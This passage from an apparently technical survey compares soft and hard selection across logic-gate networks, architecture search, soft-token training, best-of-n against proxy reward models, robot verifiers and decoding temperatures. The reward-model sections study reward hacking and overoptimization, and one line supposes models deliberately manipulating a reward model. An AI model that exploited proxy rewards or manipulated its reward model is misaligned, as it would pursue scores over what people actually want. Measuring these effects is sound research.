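With more neurons, the result can be just as bad even when each neuron is closer to certain. A network trained on hard draws could have the same problem, because random draws would also give ten active neurons on average. But the number of active neurons would vary by about three from draw to draw, and this variation would push training toward making each neuron consistently on or off.

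Gerlach also measured how the loss changes in real networks when one neuron switches to its top gate and the others stay soft. The spread of the neuron's weights predicted this change poorly, with rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.45 across layers. Multiplying the change in the neuron's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output gave a better predictor, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.99.

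The same measure failed to identify a better gate than the top one. The gates that looked best often changed the neuron's output a lot, and a gradient predicts only the effect of small changes. When Gerlach considered only gates that changed the output slightly, the apparent improvement disappeared on fresh data.

### Architecture search

Differentiable architecture search (DARTS) used the same idea before logic-gate networks did. It chooses which operation, such as a filter or a skip connection, to use at each position in a neural network. It trains a network that mixes all the candidate operations at each position with softmax weights, then keeps the one with the highest weight there.

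When the weights are nearly equal, choosing one operation by argmax is close to arbitrary. If three operations have weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, argmax removes two-thirds of the mixture that later layers learned to use, and slightly different training might have kept another operation. Even a large weight may not identify the most useful operation. Gerlach cites 2021 work by Ruochen Wang and colleagues, who showed that the weights need not reflect how much each operation contributes and proposed testing each operation's effect on the task instead.

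Yousefi and colleagues point out that designers can usually retrain the chosen architecture, which reduces the damage from selection. Because retraining changes the weights, the final accuracy does not measure a selection gap. Logic gates, by contrast, have no weights to retrain. Logic gate networks also have a far larger search space, with more than 10^3,600,000 possible networks for CIFAR-10 compared with up to about 10^18 in conventional architecture searches. The curvature argument comes partly from architecture search, where Chen and Hsieh's Smooth DARTS perturbs the weights during the search to find flatter solutions.

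### Comparing the remedies

Lowering the temperature of a mixture shrinks the gap between training and deployment, because one option gets nearly all the weight. But *Align Forward, Adapt Backward* explains that it also makes the gradient vanish. The top option is almost identical to the mixture, so its weight receives little gradient, and the other options have too little weight to receive a useful one. Lowering the temperature gradually delays this problem until most choices are settled.

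A training loss can also penalise high-entropy selection weights, the reverse of an entropy bonus. In Gerlach's construction, such a penalty would favour the right solution, in which exactly ten neurons are certain to output 1. Training would still have to find that solution, and low entropy in every neuron would not prove that it had.

Another option is to freeze neurons at their top gates partway through training. Gerlach compared several versions on CIFAR-10. The table gives the test accuracy of the final hard networks, with standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.8 points.

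| Method | Compact network, small | Compact network, medium | Tree network, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax only after training | 64.63% | 67.67% | 59.29% |
| Freeze each neuron when its entropy settles | 64.11% | 68.47% | 59.97% |
| Freeze each neuron when the predicted effect is good | 66.25% | 69.34% | 60.76% |
| Freeze all neurons at once | 66.41% | 69.26% | 60.50% |
| CAGE | 63.32% | 68.23% | 59.98% |

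Freezing all neurons at once did about as well as choosing when to freeze each one. Time spent training with hard gates seems to matter more than the exact schedule. CAGE has no selection gap, but on the compact network it was slightly less accurate than applying argmax after training.

Hard choices during training can also make a network commit too early. In *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), a network learned to route inputs to Boolean operations. With hard draws and the straight-through estimator, it settled on a poor assignment and stayed at 88.5% accuracy. When the routing started soft and hardened gradually, accuracy reached 100%. The shortfall is better understood as a failure to explore than as a discretization gap, as the paper describes it, because the network was already making hard choices in training.

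Training can use hard choices for the wiring as well as the gates. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) applies the straight-through estimator to the wiring, so each neuron uses only its highest-weighted connections during training. If a network instead learns its gates and wiring as mixtures, both have to be discretized at deployment.

### Language models trained on soft tokens

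A language model can also take a mixture of tokens as input. It represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers, and normally receives the embedding of the token it has just written. With soft tokens, it instead receives the average of all token embeddings, weighted by each token's probability. The model can then reason through a series of these mixtures before it writes an answer in ordinary tokens.

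In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models with soft tokens. Soft tokens have no randomness, so they added normally distributed noise to each one so the model could explore. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a reward based on the final answer. They trained other copies with ordinary tokens sampled at temperature 1.

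They then tested each model with both kinds of reasoning, with and without randomness, and always chose the final answer greedily. The table shows how often the smaller Llama model, after training on GSM8K, solved a GSM8K problem in one attempt.

| Reasoning in training | Ordinary tokens, greedy | Ordinary tokens, sampled | Soft tokens, no noise | Soft tokens, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4% | 45.0% | 68.4% | 65.2% |
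| Ordinary tokens, sampled | 75.9% | 74.3% | 75.7% | 74.2% |
| Soft tokens, noise | 77.2% | 70.5% | 74.5% | 74.1% |

For the model trained on soft tokens, the selection gap is +3.1 points when switching to greedy ordinary tokens and −3.6 points when switching to sampled ones. Butt and colleagues call both "hard" inference, but only greedy decoding is hard selection in the argmax sense. Results varied by 1 to 3 points between training runs, so neither gap is precise.

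The model trained on ordinary tokens gained only 1.6 points from switching to greedy decoding. Training on samples had made its sampled reasoning much more reliable but less varied. Soft training did not use tokens drawn at T = 1, which would explain why sampling still lowered the soft-trained model's scores. That model's reasoning stayed more varied, however: with 32 sampled attempts per problem, it solved 97.9% of the problems at least once, compared with 94.1% for the model trained on ordinary tokens.

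Butt and colleagues conclude that ordinary tokens generally work best at test time, even after soft training. Their comparisons do not isolate the cause, but much of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy can come from removing the noise. After soft training, the larger Llama model solved 69.0% of GSM8K problems with noisy soft tokens, 81.6% with noiseless soft tokens and 82.6% with greedy ordinary tokens. Replacing mixtures with tokens added only one percentage point. This difference is small partly because a confident model gives one token most of the weight, so the mixture is already close to that token's embedding. The models had also learned language from ordinary tokens.

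Ordinary tokens have a clearer advantage with repeated attempts. Over 32 attempts, the smaller model scored 97.9% with ordinary tokens and 94.2% with noisy soft tokens. Sampling at T = 1 can produce quite different lines of reasoning, while the added noise seems to produce less variety.

Soft training did not always improve greedy accuracy. When the smaller Llama model trained on a harder dataset, MATH, greedy decoding solved 49.1% of a 500-problem test after ordinary training and 44.5% after soft training. When the larger Llama model trained on GSM8K, ordinary training cut its score on the same test from 44.4% to 20.2%, whereas soft training left it at 44.7%. Soft training changed the models less, which limited both gains and losses in accuracy.

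### Gumbel noise in place of normal noise

In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) object to adding noise directly to the embeddings. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, so many different changes in token probabilities could produce the same change in the mixture. When a noisy mixture leads to a correct answer, it is therefore unclear which tokens' probabilities training should increase. Their method instead adds Gumbel noise to each token's log-probability and mixes the embeddings with a Gumbel-softmax at T = 0.1. It records every token's noisy score, so it can compute how likely those scores were and adjust the individual probabilities.

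They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared their method with GRPO on ordinary tokens across five mathematics tests. On average, their method scored 0.13 points higher with a single attempt and 2.19 points higher with 32 attempts. The first difference is negligible, but the second is consistent with the extra variety that Butt and colleagues found.

The main comparisons test these models only on soft tokens, so they don't show whether the gains would hold with ordinary tokens. In the same comparisons, models trained with GRPO on ordinary tokens scored about the same when switched to soft tokens in two cases and 1 point lower in the third.

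Zheng and colleagues also report a clear lead over the earlier soft-token method. On the 500-problem test, their smaller Llama model scored 47.2%, against 41.3% for the model that Butt and colleagues had trained on the same data. The earlier model's 41.3% was measured with noisy soft tokens. With greedy ordinary tokens, it scored 44.7%, which removes more than half of the difference. On GSM8K, the earlier model's 77.9% with greedy tokens is slightly higher than the newer one's 77.6%. Because the two studies allowed very different response lengths, these scores don't establish which training method is better, but they do show how much the comparison depends on the way tokens are chosen at test time.

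In both studies, the reward depends on a final answer in ordinary tokens, so a mixture is rewarded only if it leads to a correct written answer. Sending a reward model's gradient directly through a mixture of answer tokens would remove this safeguard. Suppose a reward model scores two tokens at 0 each but an even mixture of them at 1. Training would then move towards the mixture, and the gain would vanish when the model had to write one token or the other. A straight-through version would score real tokens, but its gradient could still be biased.

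Training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues raised the Gumbel-softmax temperature from 0.1 to 0.25, probably because the mixtures moved too far from the embeddings the model was trained on. With two equally likely tokens, one gets more than 90% of the weight in 89% of draws at T = 0.1, but in only 73% at T = 0.25. The soft tokens that worked were therefore usually close to ordinary ones.

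## Experiments on best-of-n with imperfect reward models

As the pool of candidates grows, hard selection with an imperfect reward model often improves true quality up to a point and then lowers it. Softer selection can prevent most of that fall, but the benefit depends on the kind of mistakes the reward model makes and on how well β is tuned.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Tracking true quality with human judges would take very many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores count as the true reward by definition. They compared pairs of responses, labeling the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against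 each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

Both methods raised the gold score at first and eventually lowered it. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score R well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is zero for the starting model, and a and b are constants that differ between the two methods and between proxies. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For example, if the peak came at 19 candidates, the benefit would be gone at about 8,100. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000.

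Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell less. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same change in gold score, so the same divergence can reflect different amounts of optimization in different methods. Adding a KL penalty, like stopping training early, limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

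### What later experiments confirmed and revised

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and collected up to 300,000 comparisons. Their results support the initial square-root rise, both for best-of-n and for soft selection that tilts the distribution towards high scores.

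They also added a rule for the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. The gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no additional gain. Data helps slowly too: going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 11%. The formula levels off instead of falling, so it suggests where to stop but doesn't predict the damage from going too far.

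The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward, and the reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

Results other than a rise followed by a fall are also possible. Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold model that had learned from human preferences. In half the runs, they corrupted 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. For each of 800 prompts, they then applied each proxy to 12,600 responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

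The n at which true reward peaked depended on the proxy, so a pool size that is safe with one proxy may be harmful with another. Reward hacking was more pronounced with corrupted labels and with less training data. With some proxies, true reward fell as soon as the pool grew beyond one response, so the best n was 1. With others, it fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n, a pattern that Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking".

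### How much a tuned β recovered

When the true reward from best-of-n rose and then fell as the pool grew, soft best-of-n with a tuned β reached the same maximum and then stayed almost flat. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best β was zero, which means picking a candidate at random. So tuned soft selection made a large pool about as good as the best small one, but the small pool takes less compute to generate.

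In a more controlled experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and used a proxy that matched the true reward except among the top responses, where they reversed the relation between the two. They measured success as the chance that the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10% in true reward.

Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection did about 10% better than hard selection with around 50 or more candidates. A pool of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one response from the top 5%, so the error affects most pools of that size even though it rarely affects a single draw.

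### HedgeTune and best-of-Poisson

HedgeTune searches for the setting at which true reward stops rising. It needs a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, and it first converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. For best-of-n, it then estimates the slope of true reward with respect to n by averaging

r(u) · (1/n + log u) · n·u^(n−1)

over evenly spaced percentiles, where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u. The term in brackets is positive above the percentile exp(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 10 the dividing line is at about the 90th percentile, so the calculation weighs the true reward of roughly the top tenth against that of the rest. HedgeTune finds the n at which the two sides balance and rounds it to a whole number.

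In a test with true reward proportional to u^12·(1 − u), HedgeTune located the best-of-n peak, which is at 12 or 13 candidates by the exact formula. For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune simulates many pools and looks for the β at which proxy and true reward have zero covariance on average. This β multiplies percentiles, so it is unsuitable for raw scores. Khalaf and colleagues report that this calculation can be numerically unstable.

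A zero slope can mark a minimum as well as a maximum, as in reward grokking, so users should compare the result with nearby settings and with a single draw. The main practical requirement is having true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration using a stronger model as judge, or a reward model that costs too much for everyday use. The tuned setting then protects only against errors that the model used for calibration can detect. If true scores are unavailable but preference data exists, they recommend an ordinary search over settings.

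Best-of-Poisson applies hard selection to one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of others. Its only setting to tune is μ, the average number of extra responses, whereas soft best-of-n has two settings. With μ = 4, pools average five candidates, and about 2% of pools have only one. The returned response is at the 81st percentile on average, compared with the 83rd for best-of-five.

Occasional small pools give lower-ranked responses a chance of being selected, much as softmax weights do. Reward hacking can still occur. In the experiments, true reward under best-of-Poisson also rose and then fell as μ increased, so μ needs tuning.

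### A strong and a weak reward model

Aminian and colleagues compared ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was close to their measure of true reward, with Beaver, a weaker 7-billion-parameter model. Both selected among responses that Olmo-2, a 1-billion-parameter language model, wrote to prompts from a safety test. The true reward was GPT-4o's judgment of how harmless each response was.

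With the weak reward model, hard selection from a large pool lowered the true reward, and soft selection reduced this loss. Soft selection helped less with the strong model, because the response that model scored highest was more likely to be good. Choosing other candidates then lowers quality without avoiding many mistakes. Aminian and colleagues prove regret bounds that likewise favour hard selection when the reward model is accurate.

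The experiment has some limits. The two reward models come from different projects and differ in more than accuracy. A harmlessness score is also weak evidence of usefulness, since a response can be safe without answering the question. The published instructions to GPT-4o define scores of 0, 1 and 2 but then list the options as "1, 2, or 3", which could have confused some judgements.

### Robots with faulty verifiers

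In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both the score of the selected action and what the robot did after selection. The robot policy, π0.5, proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time. A verifier simulated five control steps of each sequence and scored it, weighting safety and task progress equally. The robot carried out the chosen sequence in a separate, accurate simulation and then planned again.

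The experimenters put errors only in the verifier. One version of the verifier added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The tests covered 60 task settings with ten repetitions each. A safe completion meant finishing the task without breaking any safety constraint.

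The table compares hard selection from 75 candidates with the soft setting that the study highlights for each error. The study divides scores by their typical spread within a pool before applying the softmax, so its β values of 2, 16 and 8 correspond to the much larger values in the table, which apply to raw scores.

| Verifier error | β for soft selection | Safe completion, hard | Safe completion, soft | Violations, hard | Violations, soft |
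|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 18 | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 652 | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 350 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

A single random proposal gave 43.8% safe completions and 10.3% violations. Hard selection was therefore slightly better than no selection on average under every error, and soft selection was better than hard selection.

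The differences are small for an experiment of this size. If the 600 episodes behind each figure were independent, the standard error of a difference in safe completion would be about 2.9 points. The 1.3-point difference under noisy positions is less than half a standard error, and the other two are about one and a half. The study also tested four values of β on the same tasks it used to report results, which tends to overstate the result for the best one.

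Noise probably obscured most of the real differences between candidates that soft selection relies on. The typical spread of scores within a pool was 0.11 with noisy positions and about 0.02 with the other two errors. If the real differences between candidates were similar in all three cases, about 95% of the variance in the noisy scores was noise. Choosing by such scores, whether softly or strictly, is close to choosing at random.

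Soft selection with a faulty arm simulation also produced more safe completions than hard selection with a perfect verifier, which had a rate of 49.8%. The perfect verifier still had the fewest violations, at 4.5%. Its score covers only five control steps, so the action with the best score may not be best for the whole task. Some of the benefit of soft selection may come from relying less on this short-term score rather than from avoiding simulation errors. Testing soft selection with the perfect verifier would help separate these two effects.

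### When the average hides the hacking

Some declines were much larger than the averages over 60 settings show. In the hardest group of tasks near a person, where the arm in the verifier responded too strongly, safe completions under hard selection fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The experimenters chose this group after seeing the results, but the decline also appeared when they increased the repetitions from 10 to 18.

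Soft selection did not restore safe completion in this group. With 75 candidates, the safe completion rate was 68%, although violations fell to 12%. Combining soft selection with different relative weights for safety and progress gave 86% safe completion and 4% violations. But when the verifier's arm responded too weakly, new weights lowered safe completion across the tasks from 54.2% to 48.8%.

A safety filter has a related weakness. The experimenters tested a rule that discards every candidate with a predicted violation and then takes the one with the most progress, using saved decisions from the tests with noisy positions. As the pool grew from 5 to 75 candidates, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 to 161. A larger pool contains more dangerous actions that the verifier wrongly predicts to be safe, and no rule that uses only the verifier's predictions can distinguish them from safe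 ones. Soft selection can only reduce the chance of choosing such an action.

### Soft and hard choices during generation

Selection can also happen repeatedly while a model builds its output. *D-DOIT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) designs stretches of DNA with a discrete diffusion model, which starts with a fully masked sequence and gradually reveals its letters. At each step, the method draws several possible next states, fills in the missing letters of each with a quick guess, and scores the completed sequences. It then chooses one state by softmax or argmax and continues from there.

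With eight candidates per step, the final rewards were as follows. The β values convert the paper's guidance strengths of 1, 4 and 8.

| β | How often soft choice took the top candidate | Final reward, soft | Final reward, argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.5% | 4.89 | 5.15 |
| 20 | 92.7% | 5.18 | 5.15 |
| 40 | 95.7% | 5.24 | 5.15 |

Soft selection did clearly worse than argmax at β = 5 and slightly better at β = 40, where the two differed on only about 4% of choices. The top candidate at one step doesn't necessarily lead to the best finished sequence, because its score depends on a guess about letters the model hasn't revealed yet. An occasional different choice also changes which candidates appear later.

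Improving the scoring helped more than softening the selection. In a similar set-up, averaging the scores of two guesses per candidate raised the final reward from 5.27 to 5.76 but increased running time by 41%. All these rewards come from the scoring model that guided the selection, so they measure how well each rule optimizes the proxy, not whether it avoids reward hacking.

### Limits of gold rewards and test-time comparisons

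A gold reward model makes large experiments affordable, but it can't reveal errors that it shares with the proxy. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, both models used the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxy was trained on the gold model's labels. If both overrated long answers, best-of-n would select longer answers and the gold score would rise whether or not the answers were better. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out the difference between gold scores and what people want. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

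The robot study avoids part of this problem by counting completed tasks and broken constraints, though only in simulation. Its success measure doesn't depend on the five-step score that guided the robot, so it could show when that score was misleading.

Most of these experiments also change the selection rule only at test time, rather than training a model under soft selection and deploying it under hard selection. In their best-of-n tests, Gao et al. and Khalaf et al. took language models trained on example responses and used a reward model to select among their outputs.

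Reinforcement learning against the same proxy could change the result, because the trained policy would already favour responses that the proxy overrates. Best-of-n would then add to existing overoptimization, and might lower true reward with as few as two candidates, even if it had helped the original model.

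## Language-model accuracy across training and test temperatures

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Researchers often train them by sampling at a temperature near 1, then test them at about 0.6. Both settings are soft, so this change is milder than a switch to greedy decoding (T = 0). Greedy decoding raises accuracy for some models and lowers it for others, and the difference is hard to measure on small tests.

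### Decoding settings in practice

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind the published AIME 2024 scores of 21 openly available reasoning models. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems in each year's test set. Developers tested eleven of the models at a temperature of 0.6, three at 0.7 and one at 0.4, mostly with top-p at 0.95. They tested five with greedy decoding and did not state a temperature for the remaining model. The number of attempts per problem ranged from 1 to 64. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes 0.6 as the default for the Qwen family of models. People who run the models can choose settings other than those used for test scores.

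Training usually uses a higher temperature than testing. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at T = 1.2 and tested it at 0.6. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, kept T at 1 throughout but lowered top-p from 0.95 in training to 0.7 in testing, to reduce variation between test runs. A lower top-p makes selection less random even when the temperature stays the same. If the likeliest token has a probability of 0.75, sampling with a top-p of 0.7 always picks it, while a top-p of 0.95 allows other tokens to be picked.

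*Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes greedy decoding as the likely choice for anyone who needs a single attempt per problem. In the paper's tests, greedy decoding did better than sampling at T = 0.8.

### Changing the training temperature

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the training and test temperatures separately. They first tested a 7-billion-parameter model, already trained on another model's worked solutions, at three temperatures. They then trained three copies of it with reinforcement learning, one at each temperature, and tested them all at 0.6, the paper's default. The table gives accuracy on two years of AIME and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The last column gives the unweighted average of the four tests.

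| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Code, v5 | Code, v6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, tested at 0.6 | 62.0% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 43.8% | 50.8% |
| Starting model, tested at 0.85 | 62.0% | 46.3% | 48.9% | 44.1% | 50.3% |
| Starting model, tested at 1.0 | 61.2% | 45.4% | 48.5% | 43.6% | 49.7% |
| Trained at 0.6 | 64.6% | 52.4% | 50.1% | 45.6% | 53.2% |
| Trained at 0.85 | 67.6% | 56.8% | 52.1% | 47.1% | 55.9% |
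| Trained at 1.0 | 65.3% | 56.7% | 51.6% | 45.7% | 54.8% |

Lowering the test temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the starting model's average by only 1.1 points, mostly because of AIME 2025. The training temperature mattered more. The copy trained at 0.6 was also tested at 0.6, so it had no selection gap, yet it scored lowest of the three. Poor exploration during training can evidently lower accuracy more than a mismatch at test time does. The table doesn't include selection gaps for the other two copies, because measuring them would require testing at 0.85 and 1.0 as well.

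Liu and colleagues explain the result through temperature-adjusted entropy, the entropy of the next-token probabilities after dividing the scores by the training temperature. They recommend a training temperature that keeps this entropy near 0.3. With natural logarithms, a choice between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.3 when their probabilities are about 91% and 9%. A response can also average 0.3 if most of its tokens are nearly certain and a few are highly uncertain.

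At a training temperature of 0.6, the entropy began at about 0.15 and stayed below 0.2, which left too little exploration. At 0.85 it rose from 0.26 to 0.38, and at 1.0 it fell from about 0.4 to 0.22. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's responses at 1.0 were poor at first, with rewards 3–4% lower than at 0.85, which pushed it to settle on safe choices. But the run at 1.0 also passed through an entropy of 0.3, so being near 0.3 doesn't by itself explain why the run at 0.85 did better. The rule of keeping entropy near 0.3 is a useful starting point based on repeated trials, but the published comparison covers only one starting model.

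A target for entropy may carry over between models better than a target for temperature, since the same temperature leaves a confident model with less randomness. In *Scaling Up RL*, training at 0.6 was unstable, and both reward and AIME accuracy fell. Training at 1.2 began with lower rewards but overtook the cooler run, and higher temperatures also worked better late in training. So 1.2 suited one model, while 1.0 was already too high for another. The training methods differed too: the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a small KL penalty and an update rule that let unlikely tokens gain probability faster, whereas Liu and colleagues dropped the KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* also found that a high temperature only delays the loss of entropy. (A later section covers training that changes the temperature on a schedule.)

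### How reinforcement learning narrows the gap

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) measures both kinds of decoding on the same weights. The experiment tested one part of the change that reinforcement learning made to a model, in isolation, on 512 held-out problems. The accuracies below are calculated from the starting scores and the reported gains.

| Training steps | Sampling, T = 1 | Greedy | Selection gap |
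|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.8% | 51.2% | +8.4 |
| 20 | 50.3% | 49.8% | −0.5 |
| 40 | 52.2% | 53.7% | +1.5 |
| 100 | 56.3% | 55.9% | −0.4 |

Sampled accuracy caught up with greedy accuracy within 20 steps, before greedy accuracy had improved. The 95% confidence interval for the greedy gain at step 100 is 0.6 to 8.8 points, so the last three gaps are indistinguishable from zero.

Most of the gain in sampled accuracy came from better choices rather than from sharper probabilities. The researchers tested this because training might have produced the observed pattern just by making the model more confident, which, like a lower temperature, would help sampling without changing the greedy output. When they raised the test temperature to 1.2, which restored the entropy the model had before training, sampled accuracy kept 11.9 of its 13.5 points of improvement.

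In the soft-token experiments described earlier, ordinary reinforcement learning also narrowed the smaller Llama model's gap on GSM8K from 26.4 points to 1.6.

### Entropy minimization and reinforcement learning

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) improved models without a reward. Their method makes a model write responses to one problem, then adjusts the weights to lower the entropy of its next-token probabilities. The problem needs no answer key, but it should be one the model solves only some of the time. Ten training steps raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six tests from 29.2% to 51.1%. Further steps kept lowering the entropy but reduced accuracy.

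Models trained with entropy minimization became less accurate as the test temperature rose, while models trained with reinforcement learning often became more accurate. Gao and colleagues hypothesize that entropy minimization strengthens tokens that are already likely, so greedy decoding works well. They suggest that reinforcement learning promotes good tokens that used to be unlikely, but often only to the middle of the ranking, so sampling them takes a higher temperature.

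Their supporting evidence is the skewness of the logits, which measures how far the distribution stretches towards high values. They pooled the logits from all positions and found a skewness of 1.54 after entropy minimization and 1.47 after reinforcement learning on top of it. This measure can't test the hypothesis, because doubling every logit makes a model much more confident, just as halving the temperature does, but leaves the skewness unchanged. Adding a constant to all the logits at one position also changes the pooled skewness without changing any probabilities.

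*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence, which counts against the second half of the hypothesis. The researchers combined Qwen3-4B-Base with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. They used the trained model's most likely token at the roughly 4% of positions where it differed from the base model's, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. On 120 AIME problems, the base model succeeded in 10.0% of attempts, the trained model in 19.3% and the combination in 18.4%. The combination achieved 90.5% of the trained model's improvement over the base model.

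The trained model's most useful tokens were therefore mostly the ones it ranked first, which greedy decoding would choose. Choosing a top-ranked token was not enough by itself, since the combination solved only 14.7% when it used the base model's own most likely token at the disagreements, after the same opening word. The experiment used a different model from those of Gao and colleagues, and it didn't test the trained model under purely greedy decoding.

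A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning checks sampled responses against the right answer and entropy minimization does not, so less likely tokens are safer to sample after reinforcement learning. This would explain why a higher temperature does less harm, but not why it sometimes helps. One reason it can help is that it breaks the repetition loops described in the next section.

Sharpening also makes scores harder to compare. *Entropy Regularization* points out that sampling a sharpened model at T = 0.8 resembles sampling the original at a lower temperature, so at a fixed test temperature a model can score higher just because it is more confident. Greedy scores avoid this problem. The untrained model's decoding settings also affect the measured gain. Gao and colleagues report a rise from 53.0% to 78.8% on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured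 64.3% for the same untrained model after tuning its decoding settings. Up to 11 of the 26 points could therefore come from how the untrained model was tested.

### One attempt or many

Average accuracy, often called pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt is right. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, matters when a verifier or a user can recognize a correct answer. Changing the temperature can raise one of these measures while lowering the other.

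Suppose a test has two questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. At T = 1 the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on the first question and 0.1 on the second.

| Temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 59% |
| 0 (greedy) | 50% | 50% |

Lowering the temperature makes the first question safer and the second nearly hopeless. Pass@1 rises slightly, while pass@16 falls by 41 points.

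In real models, too much randomness can also reduce pass@k. Zhang and colleagues drew hundreds of responses per problem from their trained model, with top-p at 0.95, and estimated pass@256 at three temperatures. The estimates were 58.25% at T = 0.4, 61.40% at 0.6 and 59.10% at 0.8. One reason for a decline at high temperatures is that long responses have more tokens where an error can occur. The trained model's responses averaged about 6,500 tokens. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the answer, 52% of responses that long would avoid such an error, compared with 27% if the chance were 2 in 10,000.

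The peak at 0.6 is not firmly established. The differences amount to three or four problems out of 120. The study's 95% interval for another pass@256 difference, 6.1 points, ran from 0.8 to 11.0. Pass@256 also depends heavily on rare successes. A problem the model solves in 2 of 512 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.4% but an estimated pass@256 of 75%.

Reinforcement learning also improved the two measures unequally. The trained model led the base model by 9.5 points at pass@1 and by 8.4 at pass@16, but at pass@256 the two were nearly equal, at 61.4% and 61.6%. Liu and colleagues, however, report that reinforcement learning still helped at large k. They started from a model that had already been trained on worked solutions, while Zhang and colleagues started from a base model, so the two starting models may have had different amounts of variety to lose. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found no consistent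 loss of pass@k, but they tested only up to k = 10. Even within that range, the AIME 2024 lead of one trained model, DeepScaleR, shrank from 9.0 points at k = 1 to 0.2 at k = 10.

### Noise on small tests

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues report that the average of 16 runs has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which implies about 7 points for a single sampled run. Hochlehnert and colleagues put the variation between single runs on small tests at 5 to 15 points. The standard deviation for independent attempts at 30 problems can't exceed 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure more likely describes the gap between the best and worst runs.

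They recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Averaging ten runs would reduce a standard deviation of 7 points to about 2.2, which is still too large for many comparisons of temperature. If eleven temperatures between 0 and 1 all had the same true accuracy, the highest measured accuracy would still be about 3.5 points above it on average, by chance.

A greedy run involves no random draws, but its accuracy is still noisy because it records only one success or failure per problem and the choice of problems is itself a source of chance. For a model with 20% greedy accuracy, the standard error on 30 problems is 7.3 percentage points. Averaging 64 sampled attempts per problem measures each problem's success rate much more finely, but it can't remove the noise from the choice of problems.

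In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base solved five of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (16.7%) with greedy decoding. Sampling at T = 0.6 gave 10.0% in one evaluation and 12.5% in another, so greedy decoding led by 6.7 or 4.2 points, depending on the evaluation. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, it led by 0.7 points.

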